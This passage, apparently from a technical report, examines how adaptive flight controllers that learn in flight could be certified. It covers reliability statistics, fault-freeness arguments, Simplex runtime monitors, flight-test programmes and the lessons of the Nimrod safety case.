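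Putting the actuator lags back makes the proof harder. With a = 1 and two lags of 0.1 seconds, the loop is stable for every fixed k from 3 to 10. It could still be unstable when k varies, because changing the gain at the wrong moments can make an oscillation grow, much as a child makes a swing go higher by standing and crouching at the right times. The circle criterion, a test that control engineers have used since the 1960s, guarantees that the loop is stable however quickly k moves between 3 and 8, but it is inconclusive for the range from 3 to 10. The designers would have to accept the narrower range, look for a better proof, or limit how fast k can change.

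A more basic limitation is that such a proof cannot cover damage that makes learning essential for safety. If every permitted value of k is safe in every condition the proof covers, the designers could safely fix k at any one of those values. For example, if damage raises a from 1 to 4, the loop with both lags is stable for k between 4 and 7.2. A fixed gain of 6 would keep both the healthy and the damaged aircraft stable without learning. Learning is essential only when no single value is safe for both, and in that case no range of values can be safe for both either.

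For the survey aircraft, a proof over all learned values could therefore support the claim that the adaptive controller doesn't endanger a healthy aircraft. It would suit the modest uses that Rushby favours, such as trimming an aircraft more efficiently. It could not support the claim that the controller saves an aircraft that a conventional controller would lose, because that depends on learning the right values in time. That claim needs a proof about the learning itself, with assumptions about the damage that engineers would have to justify beforehand or check in flight. If damage raised a above 5 in the example with both lags, no value of k would stabilise the aircraft, whatever the controller learned.

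## Can tests and flight hours demonstrate the required safety?

Tests and flights alone can't demonstrate a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, because no fleet will ever fly enough hours. Good development practice can supply part of the missing evidence if it gives engineers reason to believe that the software contains no dangerous faults. Both kinds of evidence are weaker for a controller that keeps learning.

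### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a controller causes catastrophes at a constant rate of r per flight hour. Its chance of getting through t hours without one is

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−rt)

To rule out rates of one in a billion or worse with 95 per cent confidence, testers need a test so long that a controller with r = 10⁻⁹ would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing it:

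e^(−t/10⁹) = 0.05, so t = 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 billion hours

For 99 per cent confidence, ln 100 replaces ln 20 and the test takes 4.6 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 1,000 years to complete the 3 billion hours required for 95 per cent confidence. A single failure during that test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

The target is not unreasonably strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a system that just meets it still has about a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. At 3,000 hours a year per aircraft, the fleet would fly 90 million hours over those 30 years, or 3 per cent of what the test requires. Flying all of them without a failure would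 support only a claim of about one failure in 30 million hours.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion 10-hour flights, and calculated the average wait for the first failure during testing. The wait is more than a million years with one copy of the system on test and still 114 years with 10,000 copies, and they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

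One possible shortcut is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, which is called reliability growth modelling. When Butler and Finelli applied such a model to six experimental programs, it predicted that finding just the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows so much because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

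The other shortcut is dissimilar software, in which three versions of a program vote on each result. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, two will fail together only about once in several billion hours. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independent versions would produce. Testing can't easily rule out such failures in a particular system. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and would probably never see it.

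Littlewood and Strigini show that an assessor who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability, and then sees it run for t₀ hours without a failure, should put its chance of surviving another t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is therefore 50%. To conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that the system has a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, an assessor must have given it almost the same chance before the test.

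### When the controller changes between flights

All these calculations assume a constant failure rate. Online learning changes the controller's gains, so the hours flown last year are not a sample of today's controller. Butler and Finelli mention changing failure rates only in a footnote. Testers would have to estimate the rate separately for each point in time, after putting the system into a random state that it could be in at that time. They thought it unrealistic to expect testing to work better with a changing rate, since it is already infeasible with a constant one.

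Suppose 1,000 new aircraft with learning controllers each fly 3,000 hours in their first year without trouble. Together they have flown 3 million hours, but no controller has been learning for more than 3,000. If the controllers' gains are drifting slowly towards instability, the first year's record is little help in predicting whether the aircraft will be safe in their fifth year.

Software repairs cause a milder form of the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault of unknown severity, and that only a long run without failures seems able to restore full confidence. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) similarly notes that a robot's earlier failure data become obsolete when engineers redesign or update it. A learning controller changes far more often than a repaired program, but its changes follow a rule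 that engineers can study in advance.

Designers could avoid much of the problem by returning the gains to the same starting values before every flight. Each flight would then test the same controller, so the hours could be added together. Resetting them would defeat the purpose of a controller that gradually learns to trim an individual aircraft. A rescue controller would lose much less, because the damage and the recovery happen within one flight.

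Recent statistical work addresses parts of this problem, mostly for road vehicles. *CUBICS* (2026) replaces a single failure probability for a learned component with a separate one for each kind of situation. An assessor could similarly estimate one for each range of learned gains, but dividing the flight hours among 100 ranges would leave each with a hundredth of the data on average. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) estimates how much a reliability claim is weakened when the records show that a failure occurred but not what kind it was. Flight records that left out the gains would create a similar gap, because nobody could tell which gains the controller had used in any given hour.

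*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the usual assumption that test results are independent. That assumption is doubtful for a learning controller, because its gains depend on earlier flights. These methods can stop an assessor from claiming too much, but they don't make up for the missing flight hours. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) still says that systems that change themselves create new measurement problems.

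### Simulated hours

Simulated hours accumulate much faster than flight hours. Ten thousand computers, each running 1,000 times faster than real time, could complete 3 billion hours in less than two weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that fast computers have made very extensive testing feasible. The main doubt is then whether engineers can trust the simulator and the test oracle, the means of judging whether each result is acceptable.

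Jacklin describes a common method in which engineers pick a few values for each uncertain parameter and simulate every combination. With five values for each of n parameters, this takes 5ⁿ runs.

| Parameters | Runs | Time at one run per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 2 minutes |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 113 days |
| 15 | 30.5 billion | 967 years |

Jacklin's paper gives 243 (3⁵) runs for three parameters, apparently a misprint for 125 (5³). Even a fairly simple adaptive controller could have more than ten parameters, counting its learned gains as well as airspeed, altitude and weight.

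Engineers can instead draw the test conditions at random, and the number of runs they need then doesn't depend on the number of parameters. About 3,000 random runs without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 conditions drawn in the same way would cause a failure. But engineers first have to decide how likely each condition is. Flight records can supply these probabilities for airspeed and weight, but there are no comparable records of how often wings lose particular pieces.

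Guided search directs simulation runs toward likely failures. Jacklin describes a NASA tool called RASCLE, which finds the direction of parameter change that reduces stability fastest and then tries values further in that direction, to find unstable regions in as few runs as possible. Another NASA team used machine learning to sort simulation results and identify the parameter ranges that mattered most. Guided search is a good way to find design mistakes, but it can miss an isolated region of instability. It also doesn't give a failure rate, because the runs are not a random sample of the conditions the aircraft will meet.

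*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) addresses this gap between finding a failure and knowing its frequency by combining random sampling with symbolic analysis, which reasons about whole regions of inputs at once. The combination is most useful when failures are rare but concentrated in a few regions, as they could be for a controller that becomes unstable only with certain gains. It still requires a known or estimated distribution of inputs.

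Running a simulator for longer cannot reveal a failure that depends on something the simulator leaves out. In the earlier example of a slowly rising gain, the aircraft became unstable only because its actuators took time to respond. In a simulator without those lags, the rising gain would make the aircraft steadier, and a billion simulated hours would not reveal the instability. If engineers think there is a 1 per cent chance that their simulator has an omission this serious, more simulated hours won't reduce that doubt. *Safety Cases for Certification* (Rushby, 2008) cites a result by Littlewood and David Wright that, under some starting beliefs, more tests without a failure should lower an assessor's trust in the test oracle instead of raising confidence in the system.

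Engineers can make the simulation more realistic in stages, adding better aerodynamics, then the actual flight computer, then a pilot in a moving cockpit. But a test with a real pilot has to run at normal speed, which makes 3 billion hours impractical again. Jacklin expects simulation to be central to certifying adaptive controllers, and notes that developers would have to prove that it matches real flight. That is hardest for a badly damaged aircraft, because there are few real flights to compare with.

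### Good practice as evidence that there are no faults

An assurance level doesn't imply a failure rate, but Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that good practice is evidence of how likely the software is to be perfect, meaning free of dangerous faults. This is the best defence of process evidence, and it partly answers Jacklin's doubt, because on this argument following good practice can support a claim about the software itself.

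Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, set out how such a claim would work. Let p be the probability that the software is fault-free, and q the probability that it fails on any one flight if it is not. Then

P(no failure in n flights) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The first term does not shrink as n grows. If p is 0.99, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that the software will never cause a catastrophe on any aircraft of the type, however long the type stays in service. No practical amount of testing could directly support that claim.

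But if the software does have a fault, q might be large. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, observe that the public would probably not accept a 10 per cent chance of a fault that brings down one flight in 100. They therefore add evidence from operation. After m flights without a failure, the chance of surviving n more is

R = [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^(m+n)] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^m]

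An assessor who doesn't know q can use the value that gives the lowest R. That value lies between the extremes, because software with a very small q would probably survive the next n flights, and software with a large q would probably have failed already. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that this method, a form of conservative Bayesian inference, never overstates R, whatever the assessor should have believed about q.

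Take p = 0.9, with 1,000 flights completed and 1,000 to come. Writing x for (1 − q)^1000, the formula becomes

R = (0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

This is smallest when x is about 0.487, which corresponds to a failure on one flight in 1,400. R is then 0.974, so the software has at least a 97.4 per cent chance of completing the next 1,000 flights without a failure. The table gives the corresponding lower bound for other cases, all after 1,000 flights without a failure.

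| Flights to come | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| 1 million | 50.2% | 90.1% | 99.0% |

The guarantee falls towards p as it covers a longer future period, and if p were zero there would be no guarantee. Rushby and colleagues think this explains how certification works in practice. Flight tests before approval only have to justify operating a small fleet for perhaps the first six months, not the whole life of the type. Safe flights in that period then help to justify the next six months with a larger fleet. They proposed this theory in 2014 and suggested asking certifiers whether they found it plausible.

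The worst-case method gives a much higher chance of failure than treating every value of q as equally likely. In the example, it puts the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 flights at up to one in 38, compared with about one in 18,000 if all values are equally likely. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore warn against the equal-likelihood assumption, which seems cautious because it implies that faulty software fails on half its flights on average. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) develops the worst-case approach further by taking the lowest answer from all the starting beliefs that fit what the assessor is willing to state. As the assessor states more, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

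The weak point is finding a value for p. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest relying on an organisation's record with similar products, or on how many faults its checks are known to catch, but they admit that such data are not widely available. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the simplest case. If a development method has succeeded in all k previous uses, and the assessor began with no opinion, the chance that it will succeed next time is (k + 1)/(k + 2). Eight successes give a probability of 0.9, and 98 are needed to reach 0.99. Even the number of successes is uncertain, because a product that has never failed may still contain a fault.

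While no civil adaptive controller had been certified, k was zero for such controllers, and the formula then gives one half, which only restates the assessor's initial ignorance. Process evidence would need support from proofs or other analysis to justify a high p. A claim of high p is also fragile, because one failure caused by a fault reduces p to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo see this as a strength, because engineers who find a dangerous fault in supposedly fault-free software should discard the old argument.

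### One reliable channel and one that may be perfect

A probability of being fault-free is also useful when two systems protect against the same danger. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) was prompted by the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim convincingly that it had no faults. A much simpler hard-wired system could also shut down the reactor, and it was at least plausible to claim that this one had no faults.

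Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Suppose A fails on one in 1,000 demands, meaning occasions when it has to act, and B has a 0.999 probability of being perfect. Rushby explains the difference between these figures: A can be expected to fail once in 1,000 demands, whereas out of 1,000 systems built like B, only one would ever fail at all. The chance that both channels fail on a given demand is then at most

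0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

which makes the pair 0.999999 reliable.

The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. These two probabilities can be multiplied because whether B is perfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next, and once both probabilities are known, B's imperfection doesn't affect whether A fails on a random demand. The product is an upper bound because it assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. Multiplying two failure rates would be wrong, because a demand on which one program fails is more likely to be a hard one on which the other fails too.

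The result has demanding conditions. Either channel must be able to make the system safe alone, and B must be simple enough for perfection to be believable. The assessor's uncertainty about the two figures also matters, because a single mistake could raise both. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that both teams worked from the same misunderstanding, making each figure 0.1, and that both figures are otherwise zero. Each still averages 0.001, but the chance of a joint failure is now 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher than multiplying the two averages would give. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, an assessor can allow for this with three estimated numbers. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the analysis to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

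An aircraft in flight can't be made safe by shutting it down, as a reactor can. On an undamaged aircraft, a simple conventional controller might serve as channel B, although Rushby notes that if a monitor decides when to switch to alternative behaviour, the dominant factor becomes whether the monitor is perfect. Once the survey aircraft has lost part of its wing, the conventional controller can't keep it flying, so there is no second channel to include in the multiplication.

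### What "fault-free" means for software that keeps learning

Once developers freeze an ordinary program, it either contains a dangerous fault or it doesn't. A learning controller could be called fault-free in at least three senses:

- **The code carries out the learning rule correctly.** DO-178C evidence can support this, but it is not enough for the survival formula, because a correctly coded rule can still learn gains that crash the aircraft.
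- **Every set of gains the controller could learn is safe.** A proof over all permitted gains can support this for a healthy aircraft, and the claim doesn't expire as the gains change. The remaining doubt is whether the model of the aircraft, the limits on the gains and the code are right.
- **Every sequence of flights the aircraft could experience leads to safe behaviour.** This is what the formula actually requires. A controller that has to learn its way out of trouble can meet it only by learning the right gains in time, after every kind of damage that the safety case covers.

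Learning can also make past flights weaker evidence. The worst-case formula uses the same q for past and future flights, but if a faulty controller can become more dangerous as it learns, a good record no longer limits how badly it might behave later. In the example with p = 0.9, the guarantee for the next 1,000 flights would drop from 97.4 per cent to 90 per cent, the same as without the first 1,000 flights. Resetting the gains before each flight would restore the higher figure, provided the later flights took place in similar conditions.

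## Can a monitor carry the safety claim instead of the learner?

A runtime monitor can stop an adaptive controller from taking an undamaged aircraft outside safe limits, even if nobody can predict what the controller will learn. The developer then has to show that the monitor and a simpler backup controller work, and neither of those changes in flight. But the argument depends on how strongly the aircraft responds to the backup's commands. Damage can weaken that response without the monitor detecting it, so the monitor is least dependable when the aircraft is damaged, which is usually the reason for using adaptive control.

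### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, and the slogan "using simplicity to control complexity" to the computer scientist Lui Sha in 2001. The complex controller normally flies the aircraft because it performs better. If its behaviour becomes dangerous, a monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified in the usual way.

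ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) turns this idea into an industry standard. ASTM, a private standards organisation, published the first edition in 2017 with uncrewed aircraft in mind. Besides the monitor, switch and backup, the standard calls for an input manager, which checks sensor data before the monitor uses them. The untrusted component can be almost anything, including a neural network or a part designed for cars. In the standard's example of ground collision avoidance, the untrusted component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious.

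The safety case no longer has to predict what the adaptive controller will learn. It has to support four other claims:

1. The monitor detects danger early enough.
2. The backup can recover from any condition in which it might take over.
3. Switching between controllers does no harm.
4. False alarms are rare enough.

For the first two claims, designers following F3269 work out where they can establish before flight that the monitor will detect trouble, and where they can establish that the backup will keep the aircraft safe. The overlap is the system's coverage, and they must ensure that the system operates only there. (Alexander and colleagues had left developers a choice between enforcing limits in this way and building them into the controller.)

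On the third claim, the standard requires designers to prevent harmful jolts and advises them to prevent rapid switching back and forth. If an adaptive controller keeps learning while the backup is flying, it will measure movements that its own commands didn't cause, and could learn the wrong gains before it regains control. Designers can avoid this by freezing its learning whenever the backup takes over.

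### Why the switch must come at 51 degrees

Suppose the survey aircraft must never bank beyond 60 degrees. It can roll at up to 20 degrees per second, the monitor and switch take 0.2 seconds to act, and the backup can slow the roll by 40 degrees per second every second. In the worst case, the adaptive controller is rolling the aircraft at full speed when the monitor detects the problem. The bank then grows by

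20 × 0.2 = 4 degrees during the delay, and

20² / (2 × 40) = 5 degrees while the backup stops the roll.

The monitor must therefore trigger the switch at 60 − 4 − 5 = 51 degrees.

*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a study funded by NASA and the FAA, describes this reasoning as three nested regions. The outer region contains every state the designers count as safe, here any bank up to 60 degrees. The middle region contains the states from which the backup can still keep the aircraft inside the outer region, which at full roll speed means banks up to 55 degrees. The inner region, which ends at 51 degrees, contains the states from which the aircraft will still be in the middle region when the backup takes over, whatever the adaptive controller commands in the meantime. It therefore doesn't matter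 what the controller has learned.

A fixed threshold of 51 degrees would also cause false alarms. A steady turn at 55 degrees is safe but would trigger the switch. The monitor could allow for the current roll rate instead. If the aircraft isn't rolling, and the adaptive controller can't start a roll more sharply than the backup can stop one, the monitor could delay the switch until about 58 degrees. F3269 permits moving thresholds like this, but warns that they may be imprecise and need an extra safety margin.

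If damage halves the backup's power to stop a roll, stopping takes 10 degrees instead of 5, so a switch at 51 degrees lets the aircraft reach 65. As at Warsaw, the software would have done exactly what its requirements specified. The table also shows the effect of damage that lets the aircraft roll twice as fast.

| State of the aircraft | Switch needed at | Bank reached if the switch stays at 51 degrees |
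|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 51 degrees | 60 degrees |
| Half the stopping power | 46 degrees | 65 degrees |
| Twice the maximum roll rate | 32 degrees | 79 degrees |
| Both | 12 degrees | 99 degrees |

The designers could set the switch at 12 degrees for every flight, but the adaptive controller could then barely turn the aircraft. If the damage rolls the aircraft harder than the remaining ailerons can oppose, no threshold will work. Operation outside the system's coverage is beyond the scope of F3269. Designers can keep an aircraft within coverage by restricting it from bad weather or high speeds, but they can't stop a wing from breaking.

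Peterson and colleagues say that the safety regions should account for the aircraft's configuration as well as its motion. To allow for the damage in the example, the monitor would have to estimate the remaining stopping power from flight data and move the threshold to 46 degrees. This is system identification, which many adaptive controllers already perform, so the monitor would need much the same evidence as the controller it was supposed to make safe. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) make a similar point about monitors for machine learning in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*. They argue that if the decision to switch has to deal with uncertainty, the switching logic may become a complex function that is at least as hard to assure as the one it guards.

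Researchers have tried to make the backup more capable. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds a monitor for uncertainty and a backup that can handle a class of physical failures as well as software ones. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof of the backup's safety with checks during operation, which lets designers use more powerful backups, such as neural networks. Either method could extend protection to some damaged aircraft. Designers would still have to specify which failures the RSimplex backup can tolerate, and the black-box method would need a model good enough to predict whether the backup's commands will keep the damaged aircraft safe.

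### How much work the monitor saves

The monitor, switch and backup must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise need. For a flight controller whose failure could be catastrophic, Nagarajan and colleagues would require Level A for all three. Peterson and colleagues would then allow a lower level for the complex controller, or possibly none.

Fenn and colleagues read current practice more strictly. They say that if the protected system needs Level A, a learned function inside it can drop no lower than Level C, and the developer can claim this reduction only once in the design. The monitor must also correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions, and no such failure may disable the monitor. They think isolation could satisfy this last condition, but doubt that developers can meet the others for machine learning.

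Detection should be easier for flight control than for some uses of machine learning. An aircraft can measure its own bank angle, whereas a monitor that looks for unfamiliar camera images may itself depend on machine learning. The Level C condition could be harder to meet, because the adaptive controller would still need written requirements.

Peterson and colleagues tried the method on paper with an imaginary five-seat electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically, based on an Uber design. A monitor supervised an advanced automatic landing function, and the backup was a less automated mode for a highly trained pilot. By their count, the conventional approach would require 880 software assurance activities and the monitored one 848, a saving of less than 4 per cent. Both would require another 110 activities at aircraft and system level. The counts are not weighted by the size of each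 activity.

They expected a larger benefit when developers update the advanced function, because nobody would have to verify the monitor again. In one scenario, the number of activities fell by up to a factor of seven. But they also expected defining the monitor's boundaries to take substantial effort, which they hadn't compared with conventional work. They recommended further research into how to show that the boundaries are correct. In the bank example, the rule "switch at 51 degrees" takes a line or two of code. Most of the work is showing that 20 degrees per second, 0.2 seconds and 40 degrees per second squared are the right numbers for the aircraft.

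The monitor also must not fail for the same reason as the controller. If both rely on one bank sensor and that sensor sticks at 30 degrees, the controller could roll the aircraft onto its back while the monitor still reads 30.

### Adapting only as a last resort

Rushby prefers to reverse the roles, so that a conventional controller flies the aircraft and the adaptive one takes over only when the conventional one can no longer control it. Faulty learning then can't affect a healthy aircraft unless the switch operates by mistake. Peterson and colleagues suggest that such a damage-adaptive backup might qualify as equipment that improves safety but isn't required by the rules. The conventional controller would then have to meet the certification targets by itself, and the developer could present the chance that the backup saves the aircraft as an extra safety margin.

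A false alarm is much less dangerous in Simplex, where it gives a healthy aircraft to a controller that engineers have fully verified, than in the reverse arrangement, where it gives the aircraft to the controller they understand least. This is why the monitor's own perfection matters most when Rushby applies the two-channel reliability result to such a switch.

Rushby proposes deriving the monitor from the safety case for the conventional controller. That case should list every assumption that safe operation depends on, for example that the ailerons can stop a roll at 40 degrees per second squared. The monitor checks these assumptions in flight and triggers the adaptive mode if one is violated. If the list is complete and precise, the developer can argue that the aircraft enters this mode only when no conventional option remains. Rushby is less hopeful in his slides on adaptive control,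 where he calls an automatic switch impossible to certify.

Precision matters because a false assumption doesn't always put the aircraft in danger. If the stopping power is 35 instead of 40, the assumption is false, but a conventional controller would probably still work. The monitor has to detect the point at which conventional control is lost, and that point is hard to establish for a damaged aircraft.

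Rushby uses American Airlines Flight 903, an A300 whose software rejected a real roll rate as implausible in 1997, to warn about automatic recovery mechanisms. The software did not cause the upset. The NTSB (1997), the American accident investigator, found that the crew let the airspeed fall too low while levelling off, stalled the aircraft, and then failed to use proper recovery techniques. In 1998 the NTSB called for a software change to stop the pilots' electronic displays resetting during an upset. It also noted that the airline's guidance on recovering from unusual attitudes did not mention that the displays might go blank during manoeuvres.

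The reset affected the displays and did not switch flight controllers, so the comparison with adaptive control is only partial. But designers could easily repeat the mistake. An airliner rarely rolls faster than 40 degrees per second, so a higher reading usually suggests a faulty sensor. F3269 requires similar plausibility checks on the data that reach its monitor. If designers base the limits on normal flights, the input manager could discard accurate readings during an upset and leave the monitor without the data it needs.

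### What has flown

NASA flew a modified F-15 with a neural network that learned in flight and added corrections to the commands of a more conventional controller. In 2007, John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported on tests in which the flight computer simulated a jam by holding one stabilator, a movable horizontal tail surface, still. Pilots tried to fly in formation with and without the network's help. Learning generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, but the pilots tended to set off oscillations in roll with their own corrections.

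These mixed results are valuable because they come from a real aircraft. They show that adaptation can help on one axis and cause trouble on another. But the engineers could end the simulated jam at any time and return to conventional control. An aircraft that has lost part of its tail has no such backup, so the tests could not show that a monitor and backup would protect it.

The F-15 project also let NASA try out a monitor for the learning itself. *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, by Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues, describes the Confidence Tool, which estimates the variance of the network's outputs while it learns. A small variance suggests that the network's estimate is reliable, and a large one can signal that learning should stop. *Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* (Jacklin, 2006) shows a result for a two-degree stabilator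 failure in which high confidence coincided with small control errors.

That result is encouraging, but the tool can't distinguish the best solution from one that is only better than its immediate neighbours, so a network could settle on the wrong answer and still receive a high confidence score. A steady network doesn't guarantee a safe bank angle, so the tool would be more useful for supervising the learning than as the aircraft's only protection.

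Automatic ground collision avoidance provides much stronger evidence that a monitor and backup can work in service. The US Air Force began fitting such a system to its F-16s in 2014. The system continually predicts the path of an emergency recovery and compares it with a terrain map. When there is barely enough room left to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. By the early 2020s, its developers credited it with saving more than ten pilots. Nobody can write a complete specification for a pilot's behaviour either, so this is a fair test of the Simplex idea. But the predictions rely on accurate figures for how quickly an F-16 can roll and climb. If damage made the aircraft slower to respond, the recovery could start too late, as in the bank example.

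Between December 2022 and September 2023, machine-learning software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 test flights in a US military programme. Some of these were practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off, but never had to during the dogfights. In 2025 the Swedish company Saab and the German company Helsing flew a Gripen E fighter with an AI agent in control, again with a safety pilot. In both programmes the software had learned its tactics before take-off, so these flights provide little evidence about online learning. Flights without an intervention are also weak evidence that a monitor or safety pilot can recover the aircraft, because the recovery is never tested.

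Online learning has made more progress on small drones. In 2025, Jiahe Pan, Davide Scaramuzza and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported a quadrotor controller that keeps refining its model of the drone from flight data and uses that model to retrain itself. It adjusted to unfamiliar disturbances, such as wind or an added load, with about five seconds of training. This makes it more plausible that a controller could learn quickly enough to save a damaged aircraft. In the bank example, though, an aircraft rolling at 20 degrees per second would roll 100 degrees in five seconds, so something else would have to keep it under control while the controller learned.

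### Checking the safety case in flight

A monitor can also check whether the safety case still applies. Rushby observes in *Runtime Certification* (2008) that certifiers traditionally examine a system and its evidence in their final form, which is impossible if the system creates some of its functions while running. Rushby suggests basing approval on an explicit safety case and doing some of the checks while the system is operating.

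Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli developed a related idea, dynamic safety cases, in 2015. These link parts of the argument to data from operation, so that engineers or software can update the level of confidence in the argument as the data arrive. Pai and colleagues later applied a dynamic assurance case to an aircraft that taxied using a learned vision component. Their method used live data to estimate the probability that the aircraft would stay close enough to the centreline. If that probability fell too low, the aircraft could slow down or stop.

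An aircraft in flight can't stop, so a warning is useful only if there is still something safe to do. Suppose the survey aircraft moves its ailerons slightly once a minute and measures the response. If the stopping power has fallen from 40 to 20 degrees per second squared, the monitor could lower its threshold from 51 degrees to 46, or the aircraft could restrict itself to gentle turns. These measurements are product evidence about one aircraft on the day it flies. But if damage happens just after a test, while the aircraft is rolling at full speed through 50 degrees, the next test will come too late.

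Such checks also cover only assumptions that someone has written down and can measure. The test movement might show that the ailerons still work but not that the wing will break in the next strong gust. A passed check therefore supports only the claim that the listed assumptions appeared to hold when the monitor last tested them.

Using service data to tighten limits automatically is safer than using it to relax them. If the measured stopping power drops, switching to the backup earlier is a reasonable precaution, provided the backup can still fly the aircraft. A year without trouble is a weaker reason to allow steeper banks, because the aircraft may never have needed its full stopping power. Before relaxing a limit, the developer would need new evidence that the backup could recover from the steeper bank.

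## How can a safety case mislead, and can its argument be checked?

A safety case can mislead if the people who write it assume the conclusion from the start, overlook a hazard, or claim more than their evidence supports. Software can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but people have to judge whether the premises are true. The best safeguard is to search deliberately for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. This quickly exposes the weakness of arguing that a controller is safe because its developers followed good practice.

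### How a convincing case can be wrong

Suppose the survey aircraft's developers begin by assuming that their controller is safe. When a simulated flight ends in an oscillation, they may blame the simulator, repeat the flight, and put only the second result in the safety case. They may also miss a hazard. Ice, for example, changes the shape of the wing and could lead the controller to learn the wrong gains. If nobody thinks of ice, every hazard on the list can still have a remedy, and the case will look complete.

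A safety case can also claim more than its evidence supports, even when that evidence is sound. For example, a developer might simulate a few kinds of wing damage and claim that the controller copes with damage in general. Developers can even write the document without doing the thinking it is supposed to record. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls this a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

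### The Nimrod safety case

The Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Charles Haddon-Cave's independent inquiry, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Engineers had introduced the underlying design flaws in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

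The aircraft's safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005, should have caught the danger. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to the Review's executive summary, BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the duct, was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the task. The ministry's team failed to read the reports carefully and later rated H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

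Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence, but it supported a weaker claim than they thought, because the permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for only about half of that time and the aircraft were getting old.

In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that nobody at the Nimrods' base had helped to write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed. He also complained that auditors of military safety cases tended to examine the process and not the substance. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, saying that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. When audits are done this way, a safety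 case is just more process evidence, showing only that somebody wrote it and somebody else audited it.

The Review nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, because it found that a competent one would have prevented the loss. It recommended that the ministry and the armed services, not contractors, write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. It also called for them to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. Haddon-Cave proposed the name "Risk Case", to make clear that the purpose was to manage risk, not to assume safety. The name does not seem to have caught on, since the ministry's current guidance still uses "safety case". The Review also led to an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, whose manual on safety cases for air systems, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on the pitfalls.

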